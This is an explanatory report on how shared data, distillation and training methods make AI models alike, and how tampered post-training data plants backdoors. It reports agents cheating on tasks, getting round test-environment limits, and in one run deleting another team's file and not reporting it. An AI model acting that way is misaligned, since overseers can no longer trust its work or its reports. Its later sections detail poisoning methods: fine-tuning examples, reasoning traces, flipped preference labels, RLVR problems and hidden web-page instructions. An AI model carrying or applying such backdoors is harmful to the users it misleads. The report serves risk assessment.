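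How much an outsider can learn about a model's training data depends on the developer. Ai2 publishes its training data along with its models, so anyone can search it. Other open-weight developers, who let people download the finished model, often name some of their datasets in a paper but don't have to. Moonshot disclosed neither the training datasets nor the methods when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

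Closed developers, who sell access to their models but keep the models private, rarely name the datasets they train on. OpenAI made an exception in its GPT-4 technical report (2023), which says that GPT-4's training data included questions from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K. Those are also the two most reused datasets in Li and colleagues' map. We can't tell from one old disclosure what closed developers do now, but it is a reason not to assume that they avoid public data. Open models can appear to share more data than closed ones simply because their developers disclose more.

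### Many students of one teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If two developers each collect their own answers from Claude, they have no file in common, and a lineage map may show no link between them. But all the answers come from one model with its own habits and mistakes, so the teacher works like an unpublished shared dataset. A later section discusses whether a planted trait would pass from a teacher to a student with a different base model.

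The strongest evidence comes from publications by the developers that train on other models' output. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

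American developers also use Chinese models to build their own. Ai2 used Qwen3's answers to train Olmo 3. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling model partly on outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 itself, which ties the two models more closely than distillation would.

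The accusations of 2026 concern much larger amounts of data and are harder to check. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, using it as a reward model. DeepSeek's models would then have learned from Claude's judgement of good work as well as from its answers.

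Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Even if every attribution is right, we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much of the collected data the companies trained on.

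OpenAI and Google also reported similar activity in February, according to Just Security. The White House issued a memo in April, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest campaign against it so far, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

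| Student | Teacher | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, smaller Qwen models | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Alibaba researchers' own paper |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Qwen3 32B | Ai2's own paper |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Reported by Morningstar |
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Alleged by US agencies; Anthropic alleges Claude |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT | Alleged by US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI |
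| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Alleged by US agencies; Anthropic alleges Claude |
| MiniMax | Claude | Alleged by Anthropic |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Alleged by US agencies |

These allegations are less independent than they appear from the number of accusers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic argues in the same post for the chip export controls it has long supported. The agencies probably relied at least partly on the American companies' own logs. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI gave no hard evidence linking the attack to Moonshot when it accused the company on 30 September. Ruberry (2026) also covered the accusation in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

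There is even less evidence for particular models. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling to build Kimi K3, but outside researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence for it, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the accusation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

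A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry made the reverse accusation in July, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Inkling is a public example, but one model doesn't show that many companies did this.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor among several. According to Morningstar, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told MarketWatch that distillation takes up only a small part of training. The ministry doesn't need to settle that dispute. It needs to know whether the student models picked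 up the teacher's errors, and a small share of training might be enough for that. If it compares GPT, Claude and Kimi, it should allow that Kimi may have learned from both of the others. Replacing Kimi with Inkling might not help, because Inkling learned partly from Kimi.

Resellers of model access could also supply the same training data to several developers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there go through proxy services. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some of these services log their customers' exchanges and sell the logs as training data. Developers who buy the logs can't be sure which model wrote the answers. When German researchers tested a model that proxy sellers called Gemini 2.5, it scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with about 84% for Gemini 2.5 through Google's own service. The evidence for the log sales is largely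 interviews and circumstantial evidence, so this route is plausible, but its extent hasn't been measured.

American developers may themselves start altering what passes through this channel. The September advisory recommends that they subtly change their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Anthropic wrote in February that it was working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. Changing answers because one expects a rival to train on them comes close to poisoning, and if several rivals buy through the same reseller, one change could reach them all. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know. A ministry that buys access through an intermediary could be one of those customers.

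## Shared training methods and how alike they make models

Developers have guarded their data more closely than their methods. Researchers at companies and universities published most of the main post-training techniques, and a technique that works for one developer tends to appear in another's models within a year. Developers that share no vendor or dataset may therefore still train their models the same way, sometimes with the same software.

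### How the methods spread

| Method | Who published it | Who else soon reported using it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, 2017; OpenAI, for following instructions, March 2022 | Anthropic, April 2022; Meta, July 2023 |
| DPO | Stanford researchers, May 2023 | Hugging Face, October 2023; Meta, April 2024 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba, September 2024; Ai2, 2025 |
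| RLVR | Ai2, which gave it the name, November 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025; Nvidia, 2025 |

The last two methods are usually used together. RLVR supplies the rewards, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-average algorithm from the first section, uses them to train the model. Earlier algorithms needed an extra model to estimate how well an attempt was going. DeepSeek designed GRPO to work without one, which made this kind of training cheaper.

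These dates come from public accounts, and a developer with a later date didn't necessarily copy an earlier one. Several of Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and brought the method with them. Closed developers have become less open about their methods. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it didn't publish the algorithm.

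Many teams use ready-made training code. Hugging Face's free TRL library includes programs for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and ByteDance publishes a library called verl for large reinforcement learning runs. The biggest developers probably rely more on their own code. Many teams also reuse public reward models, even in research on how alike models are. For example, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used Ai2's Tülu 3 reward model to choose the best versions of their experimental models.

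### What a shared method can pass on

Developers that use the same training method share any weakness in it, but the shared method doesn't carry planted content from one developer's model to another's.

The original GRPO formula had a fault that may make a model drift towards long wrong answers, whatever data the developer uses. Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore pointed out in March 2025 that the formula divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each word of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each word of a short one. They found the same division in several open-source libraries for an older algorithm, PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. A team that had never used GRPO could therefore still have had the fault because of the library it installed.

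Ordinary programming mistakes spread in the same way. In October 2024 Hugging Face corrected one in Transformers, probably the most widely used library for working with language models. When a batch of training examples was too big for memory, the software processed it in pieces, averaged the model's error within each piece and then averaged those averages. Words in a piece with short answers therefore counted for more than words in a piece with long ones. The effect was usually small, but it reached otherwise unrelated teams because they used the same library.

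Models may also be open to the same manipulation. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to endorse one of two reasonable options, such as a name for a cat. Compared with a neutral wording, ending the question with "maybe?" made all 45 more likely to agree, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. Ending it with "right?" raised agreement by up to 32 points in some models and lowered it by up to 32 in others. Some of the extra agreement may be reasonable, since "maybe?" also softens the claim, and nobody has traced it to a particular training method. But a person who finds a wording that sways every model can use it without access to any developer's data, and a ministry official could use such a wording by accident.

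Reward models and model judges can pass on more than a formula can, because they carry what they learned in training. If someone tampered with the preference data behind a public reward model, every developer that trained with it would train towards distorted scores. Judges also pass on unintentional errors. Kim and colleagues used leading models to mark other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. When the judge and the other model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. The overrating was often worse for models from the judge's own company. If two developers use the same judge to select training data, they may both keep the same wrong answers.

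### How often models make the same mistakes

The first section's figure, that two models choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong, comes from the HELM leaderboard. Kim and colleagues also examined a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models on that leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

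On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same maker added about seven points to the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and having the same underlying architecture added about eight. On HELM, this rate would be about 74% instead of 60% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while having the same maker adds only two points. If the ministry picks the three most accurate models it can get, they will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are more likely to coincide.

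On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,000 questions and chose the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A ministry with its own set of test questions could look for the same pattern, which would suggest that two models share a component neither developer has disclosed.

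Forecasts allow a different measurement of similarity, because their errors vary in size. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. Leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes the models may have seen in training made almost no difference. All three models are now well behind current ones.

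The measure produces some of this correlation by itself, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen. Each says roughly 50% every time, with independent random variation of about 10 points. The outcomes add a variance of 0.25 to both forecasters' errors, while each forecaster's own variation adds only 0.01. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25 ÷ 0.26, or 0.96, which is higher than for any of Spiro's pairs, even though the two forecasters have no common source of information. Spiro compares the models' figure with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from an earlier paper. That comparison would be fair only if the people had answered similar questions and their errors had been measured in the same way.

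Errors in the same direction are somewhat better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average. The fault may come from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasters had erred most on roughly the same topics as the models, although Spiro could compare only five broad topics.

Whatever the cause, correlated errors limit how much the ministry can gain by averaging forecasts. In this experiment, the average correlation between forecast errors was 0.77. By the usual formula, averaging three forecasts with that correlation is about as accurate as averaging 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasts.

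### How much agreement is too much?

Judging models too alike requires a baseline for how alike independent models would be. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Nikhil Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, so the argument is partly a criticism of his own earlier approach.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. If their mistakes were independent, both should be wrong on nine questions (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). If both are instead wrong on 15, the correlation between their mistakes is (0.15 − 0.09) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.29, and the models seem to have a good deal in common.

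But suppose also that 50 of the questions are easy and each model gets 90% of them right, while the other 50 are hard and each model gets only half of them right. Even independent models will tend to fail together, because most of their failures are on the hard questions.

| Number of questions | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Each model wrong | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Both wrong, expected from difficulty | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13 |
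| Both wrong, observed | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Difficulty accounts for 13 of the 15 joint failures, which leaves two to explain instead of six. The correlation within the groups falls to about 0.12. The same effect appeared in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where students made mistakes on the same parts of the radar problem.

Jo and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the two leaderboards that Kim's team had used. They fitted a model from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. The apparent correlations shrank substantially, and some on HELM became slightly negative.

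The correction has its own weakness, because the researchers had to infer each question's difficulty from the language models' answers. If every model has learned the same false fact, they will all fail the questions about it, and the analysis will treat those questions as hard. To show the problem, Jo and colleagues first analysed OpenAI's models alone, which appeared almost unrelated even though they presumably have a lot in common. The likeness among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

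On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some similarity remained after the correction. The models formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than the kinds of question they were good at, so difficulty and specialisation don't fully explain the similarity. On HELM, it's impossible to tell from the data whether the models are independent or so uniform that the method can't detect what they share. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can fit any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent, so a more flexible statistical model wouldn't resolve this.

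The chance figure for shared wrong answers, one in three on HELM, also assumes that each question's three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one option attracts 80% of wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each, two independent models that both err will agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), more than the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed. Real questions vary, so this doesn't show that the models are independent, but it does show that the gap between 33% and 60% doesn't directly measure anything they share.

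If the ministry wants to know how often a vote among three models will fail, it should count how often they fail together on questions like its own. It doesn't need to correct for difficulty, because a wrong answer on a hard question does as much damage as any other. But if it wants to use the models' errors as evidence of a common supplier or dataset, it has to allow for difficulty first. It should estimate difficulty from another source, such as how often its own staff get each question wrong.

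### Which stage of training makes models alike

Developers could make their models less alike by changing their post-training methods if those methods cause the similarity, but this may not help much if the base models are already similar.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that preference training makes models more alike. They gave the same open-ended prompts to versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the distance between the two models' answers. The distance fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training with DPO, and to 0.164 after RLVR. The answers' wording and the content of individual sentences also became more alike,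 but the models differed more in some habits of presentation, such as the use of headings and stock opening lines.

The two models aren't independent enough to show whether DPO itself causes the drop at the DPO stage. Their base models differ, since Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Ai2 trained Olmo 3 from scratch. But Ai2 made both models, with some of the same people, and used the Tülu 3 data for Olmo 3's predecessor, so the two probably share some training data. Both were also trained partly on preference judgments from OpenAI models, GPT-4o for Tülu 3 and GPT-4.1 for Olmo 3. The drop could therefore come from DPO, shared data or similar judges. Running DPO on both base models with unrelated data and different judges would help separate these explanations.

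Qiu and colleagues also left the step from base model to fine-tuned model out of the comparison, because base models need example answers in the prompt before they respond usefully. Fortier and colleagues studied that step. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and found that Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 already repeated themselves heavily after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO and RLVR added only a little more repetition. These results measure how much one model repeats itself, not how closely two models agree.

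Their experiments with base models give more evidence about agreement between developers. They asked three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B) to complete metaphors. A bare prompt produced varied answers, but when they put a friendly assistant's opening line before it, each model mostly repeated a few answers. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. Olmo and Qwen called time a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers, while Llama called it a river in 87%. Each model's most common metaphor for nostalgia was different. The models came from different companies and had not gone through their developers' post-training, so some of the likeness must come from earlier training. However, Qwen's pretraining data may have included some assistant-style examples.

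Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning data could change these favourites. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 980 examples, including one metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. The model didn't learn implausible images, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, but it did learn one for time when the researchers repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reveals and strengthens existing preferences. However, they tested only one small model on one kind of task, and the repetition result shows that preferences can change.

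*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports similar results from a much larger survey. In it, 105 models gave one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of all responses. People vary more. In 20 categories for which researchers had earlier surveyed American students, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies on average, compared with 36% of the students' first responses.

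Parikh also gave the prompts to versions of three models saved at different stages of training. The table shows how often each version gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models.

| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

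Supervised fine-tuning makes the biggest difference in all three. Part of that difference comes from the model learning to answer in the requested form, so Parikh also checked which of the leading answers each base model gave the highest probability. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that share. This supports Fortier and colleagues' account. For Tülu 3, DPO and reinforcement learning moved answers slightly away from the common choice, so preference training doesn't always make models more conventional.

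Word frequency in English doesn't explain the pattern. If models had picked among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of replies instead of 63%. So something in the models' earlier training favours typical examples, but researchers haven't yet identified it.

The way a developer trains or runs a model can still change how conventional its answers are. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model but gave different leading answers in 40 of the 96 categories. V3.2 was among the least conventional models in the census, mainly because its answers varied more from one attempt to the next. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. The ministry might therefore get more varied answers by turning reasoning off, although they wouldn't necessarily be better.

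None of the census answers is a mistake. Three models that all name an oak have given the same correct answer out of many, and they could still give different answers on a point of law. The stage results are more useful for explaining where shared habits come from than for predicting shared errors. If the habits start in earlier training on broadly similar text, much of the everyday likeness between models existed before any data vendor or preference dataset was involved, and the ministry can learn little from it about which developers share a supplier.

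### Where models still differ

Models can agree on the content of an answer and differ in almost everything else. On a scale where 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than repeated answers from one model, the 18 models that Qiu and colleagues compared scored 0.9 for overall meaning but only 0.1 for how they opened and closed their replies. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from five open-weight model families became about 10% closer in overall meaning but about 10% further apart when compared sentence by sentence. The sentence-level measure better matched human readers' judgements of similar meaning.

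A developer's models also respond to pressure in recognisable ways. In Parikh's role-played conversations, a user pushed the model to accept a false sum or write a backdated doctor's note. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of the consequences and suggest an alternative. Google's referred to their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model, while OpenAI's gave fewer warnings. In a small test of coding agents, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In six attempts each, OpenAI's Codex always went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never did.

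Agents differ most in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of ordinary tasks that an agent can appear to finish by taking an illegitimate shortcut. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's pages and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

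| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model here cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so similar training methods don't produce the same behaviour. The three Google models cheated at rates from 8% to 63%, which makes a model's developer a poor guide to how it will act.

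Even so, the tendency is widespread. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to review agents' work on hacking exercises and flag actions outside the rules. Every model it checked had tried to cheat. The rates over 475 runs each included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These are minimum estimates, because the reviewing model may miss some cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a separate test of 22 models by the security company Dreadnode, in which all but one cheated on at least one hacking task. Explicit instructions reduced cheating, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest warning.

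Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce both the common tendency to cheat and the different rates. It makes any behaviour that earns a reward more likely, so a grader that can't tell a shortcut from a proper solution will reinforce both. A developer whose graders catch more shortcuts, or whose later training discourages them, should get a model that cheats less. Consistent with this, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI as attributing cheating in large part to the specific techniques used to train a model, and not only to how capable the model is. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly cheated by attacking other systems or searching the internet, while the Claude models more often got round the limits of their test environment.

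Different average failure rates don't show that two models fail on different tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's few lapses might all occur in scenarios where Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheats. But two models can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the models in any group that includes Astra will all cheat in at most 0.8% of cases, however closely their failures are linked. For everyday failures like these, the ministry may gain more from adding one very reliable model than from adding several that only seem different.

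## What tampered post-training data does to a single model

A model that rarely makes everyday mistakes can still have a backdoor. To judge whether one tampered dataset would affect several of its models, the ministry needs to know how much tampering it takes to change a single model, and whether the change survives the rest of the developer's training.

Researchers study tampering by poisoning part of a dataset themselves, training a model on it and measuring the attack success rate. This is the share of test prompts containing the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wanted. They also test the model on prompts without the trigger, since people would soon notice a backdoor that worsened ordinary answers.

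In most of these experiments, a model that normally refuses harmful requests is trained to comply when the trigger is present. Compliance is easy to score, but the ministry has more to fear from a model that quietly recommends a product or misstates a fact, and only a few of the studies test for behaviour of that kind.

### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning is probably the easiest stage to poison, because the attacker can write the answers the model imitates. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) found that about 100 altered examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative wherever it appeared.

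Poisoning newer models takes about as few altered examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. When they altered 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, the attack's success rate was above 90% with the trigger and near zero without it.

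An attacker also has to get a developer to use the data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned data that raises a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to train on it. They tested three tasks on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, altering 2% to 10% of the examples. In all 30 combinations, the score rose and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts. Some of the gains were artificial because the attacker also controlled the benchmark, but scores still rose by 2 to 37 percentage points when the benchmark was untouched.

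In one of the three tasks, the models learned to refuse harmless requests for help preventing self-harm or drug overdoses. The topic itself was the trigger, so the data contained no odd phrase for a reviewer to notice. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the exact percentages could change if they repeated the runs.

### Reasoning traces

Many public datasets now include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that leads to an answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) took s1K, a public set of 1,000 reasoning examples, and changed only the working in 10 organic chemistry problems, leaving every question and final answer correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B on the altered set. When they asked the model what to read on organic chemistry, it recommended an invented textbook in 79% of its answers, but it never did so on other subjects.

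False beliefs were harder to plant than advertisements. With ten altered traces in its training data, the model gave a mistaken definition of aromaticity, a basic concept in chemistry, in 43% of answers. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the correct definition, which had appeared in the model's earlier training, competed with the false one.

The planted behaviour could also appear in a different subject from the altered data. Altered chemistry problems led the model to recommend a particular VPN service in 69% of answers about online privacy, and to overstate the anonymity that VPNs give in 22%. Altering 200 of the 20,000 traces in a programming dataset made the model import the wrong software library in 98% of the relevant tasks. Anyone who published malware under that library's name could then reach the model's users.

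A developer who checked every final answer in the s1K data would have found nothing wrong and would have been reassured by the benchmark scores. The model with the VPN advertisement scored 88% on a mathematics benchmark, up from 78% before training, presumably because the other 990 examples were good.

### Preference labels

An annotator who only ranks answers has less control than one who writes them. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a malicious annotator who puts a trigger in harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

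Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts with the trigger, the rate at which it picked the harmless answer fell from about 75% to about 44%, which is worse than guessing. But the assistant trained against this reward model kept refusing harmful requests. It picked up the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,100, were altered. Even then, Rando and Tramèr had to assume that the developer reused the annotator's prompts during reinforcement learning and that nobody checked the labels.

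The two stages differ because the assistant writes its own answers during reinforcement learning. The attacker can influence how the reward model scores a harmful answer, but can't make the assistant produce one.

Three studies from 2024 extended this work. *RLHFPoison* showed that flipped labels could make a model's answers longer, which raises the cost of running it. *Best-of-Venom* got models to mention a chosen person or company favourably or unfavourably by altering 1% to 5% of the preference data. In DPO, flipped labels act on the assistant directly, and *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan et al.) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough if the attacker chose the pairs carefully, compared with about 4% for RLHF.

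Sanderson and colleagues' experiments give the clearest recent thresholds. In DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs made the attack succeed 93% of the time, and flipping 2% raised that to 100%. An attacker who had also altered 0.5% of the earlier refusals, about 22 examples, needed to flip only 1% of the pairs to reach 100%. If Sanderson and colleagues used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's version of the data, 1% is about 425 pairs. The experiments tested only a few rates, so the true minimum could be lower.

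In the RLHF experiments, corrupting 5% of the reward model's data or altering the refusals had almost no effect when done alone. Doing both planted a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. A developer who tested each stage separately could therefore conclude that both were safe.

Wu and colleagues had much less success with DPO, even though they altered 10% of the preference pairs, five times the share that gave Sanderson and colleagues complete success. Their backdoor worked on only 30% of prompts in Pythia-2.8B and 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models had nevertheless learned the altered preferences, since after training they gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 99% of the altered pairs.

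The explanation may be that DPO rewards raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if the preferred answer remains unlikely. Suppose the preferred answer's probability falls from one in a million to one in two million, while the rejected answer's falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. The preferred answer is now the more likely of the two, as intended, but the model is less likely than before to write it.

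The planted behaviours were also quite different. Sanderson and colleagues used a fixed phrase to make a model comply with harmful requests, which a model can do in many ways. Wu and colleagues wanted the model to volunteer a negative opinion whenever AI came up. The models and training set-ups differed too, so the two papers don't give a single minimum for DPO, and a percentage from one shouldn't be applied to other attacks.

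Preference poisoning doesn't need a fixed phrase either. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) flipped labels on violent requests written in an angry tone, so that the model would help any angry user who made such a request. They report that this backdoor generalized to new angry wordings better than backdoors made with earlier methods. Members of the public could set off a backdoor like this without knowing it exists, because it doesn't require a secret phrase.

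### Does training on checkable answers close the gap?

Two 2026 papers appear to disagree about whether RLVR, in which a program checks the model's answers, can be poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO, the algorithm usually used for RLVR, is essentially robust to preference poisoning because there are no outside preference labels to corrupt. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues) reports that 200 altered training problems planted a backdoor without any change to the checking program.

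Guo and colleagues added their 200 poisoned problems to sets of 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science and 10,000 programming problems, and trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On harmful requests with the trigger, the attack's average success rate rose from 14% to 69%. For models trained only on the clean problems it was about 15%, so the trigger had little effect without the poisoned training.

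The altered problems were written so that a refusal earned nothing, while an answer that complied with a harmful request could earn the reward for a correct solution. GRPO then did the rest. It weights each attempt by its advantage over the group:

advantage = (attempt's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose in a group of eight attempts, two comply and score 1, while six refuse and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each compliant attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each refusal about −0.6, so training makes compliance more likely. A group of eight refusals would not change the model, so the attack works only if the model already complies occasionally.

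Sanderson and colleagues consider an attacker who corrupts preference labels, while Guo and colleagues consider one who supplies training problems. Sanderson and colleagues argue from GRPO's design and do not test their argument. Both papers can be right, since a stage with no preference labels still uses problems that somebody wrote. They conflict only where Sanderson and colleagues' wording suggests that an attacker has no way to tamper with this stage. Guo and colleagues' experiment shows that an attacker can do so if the problems come from outside the company.

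Their attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which a reviewer is more likely to notice than a short phrase, and so far the attack works only for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. It also needed more altered examples than poisoning supervised fine-tuning, where about 50 matched the effect of 200 in RLVR. But the RLVR backdoor carried over better to harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those in training. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on these tasks 82% of the time, compared with 39% for a backdoor planted with 200 fine-tuning examples. Rando and Tramèr had found a similar difference in 2023, when their backdoor carried over to new subjects after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning alone.

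### Agent traces and environments

Developers often train an agent on traces of another agent's work, such as the pages it opened and the buttons it clicked. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in such an agent. An attacker could alter the traces or release a base model that already contains the backdoor. The third method, which was new in this study, was to tamper with the environment, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

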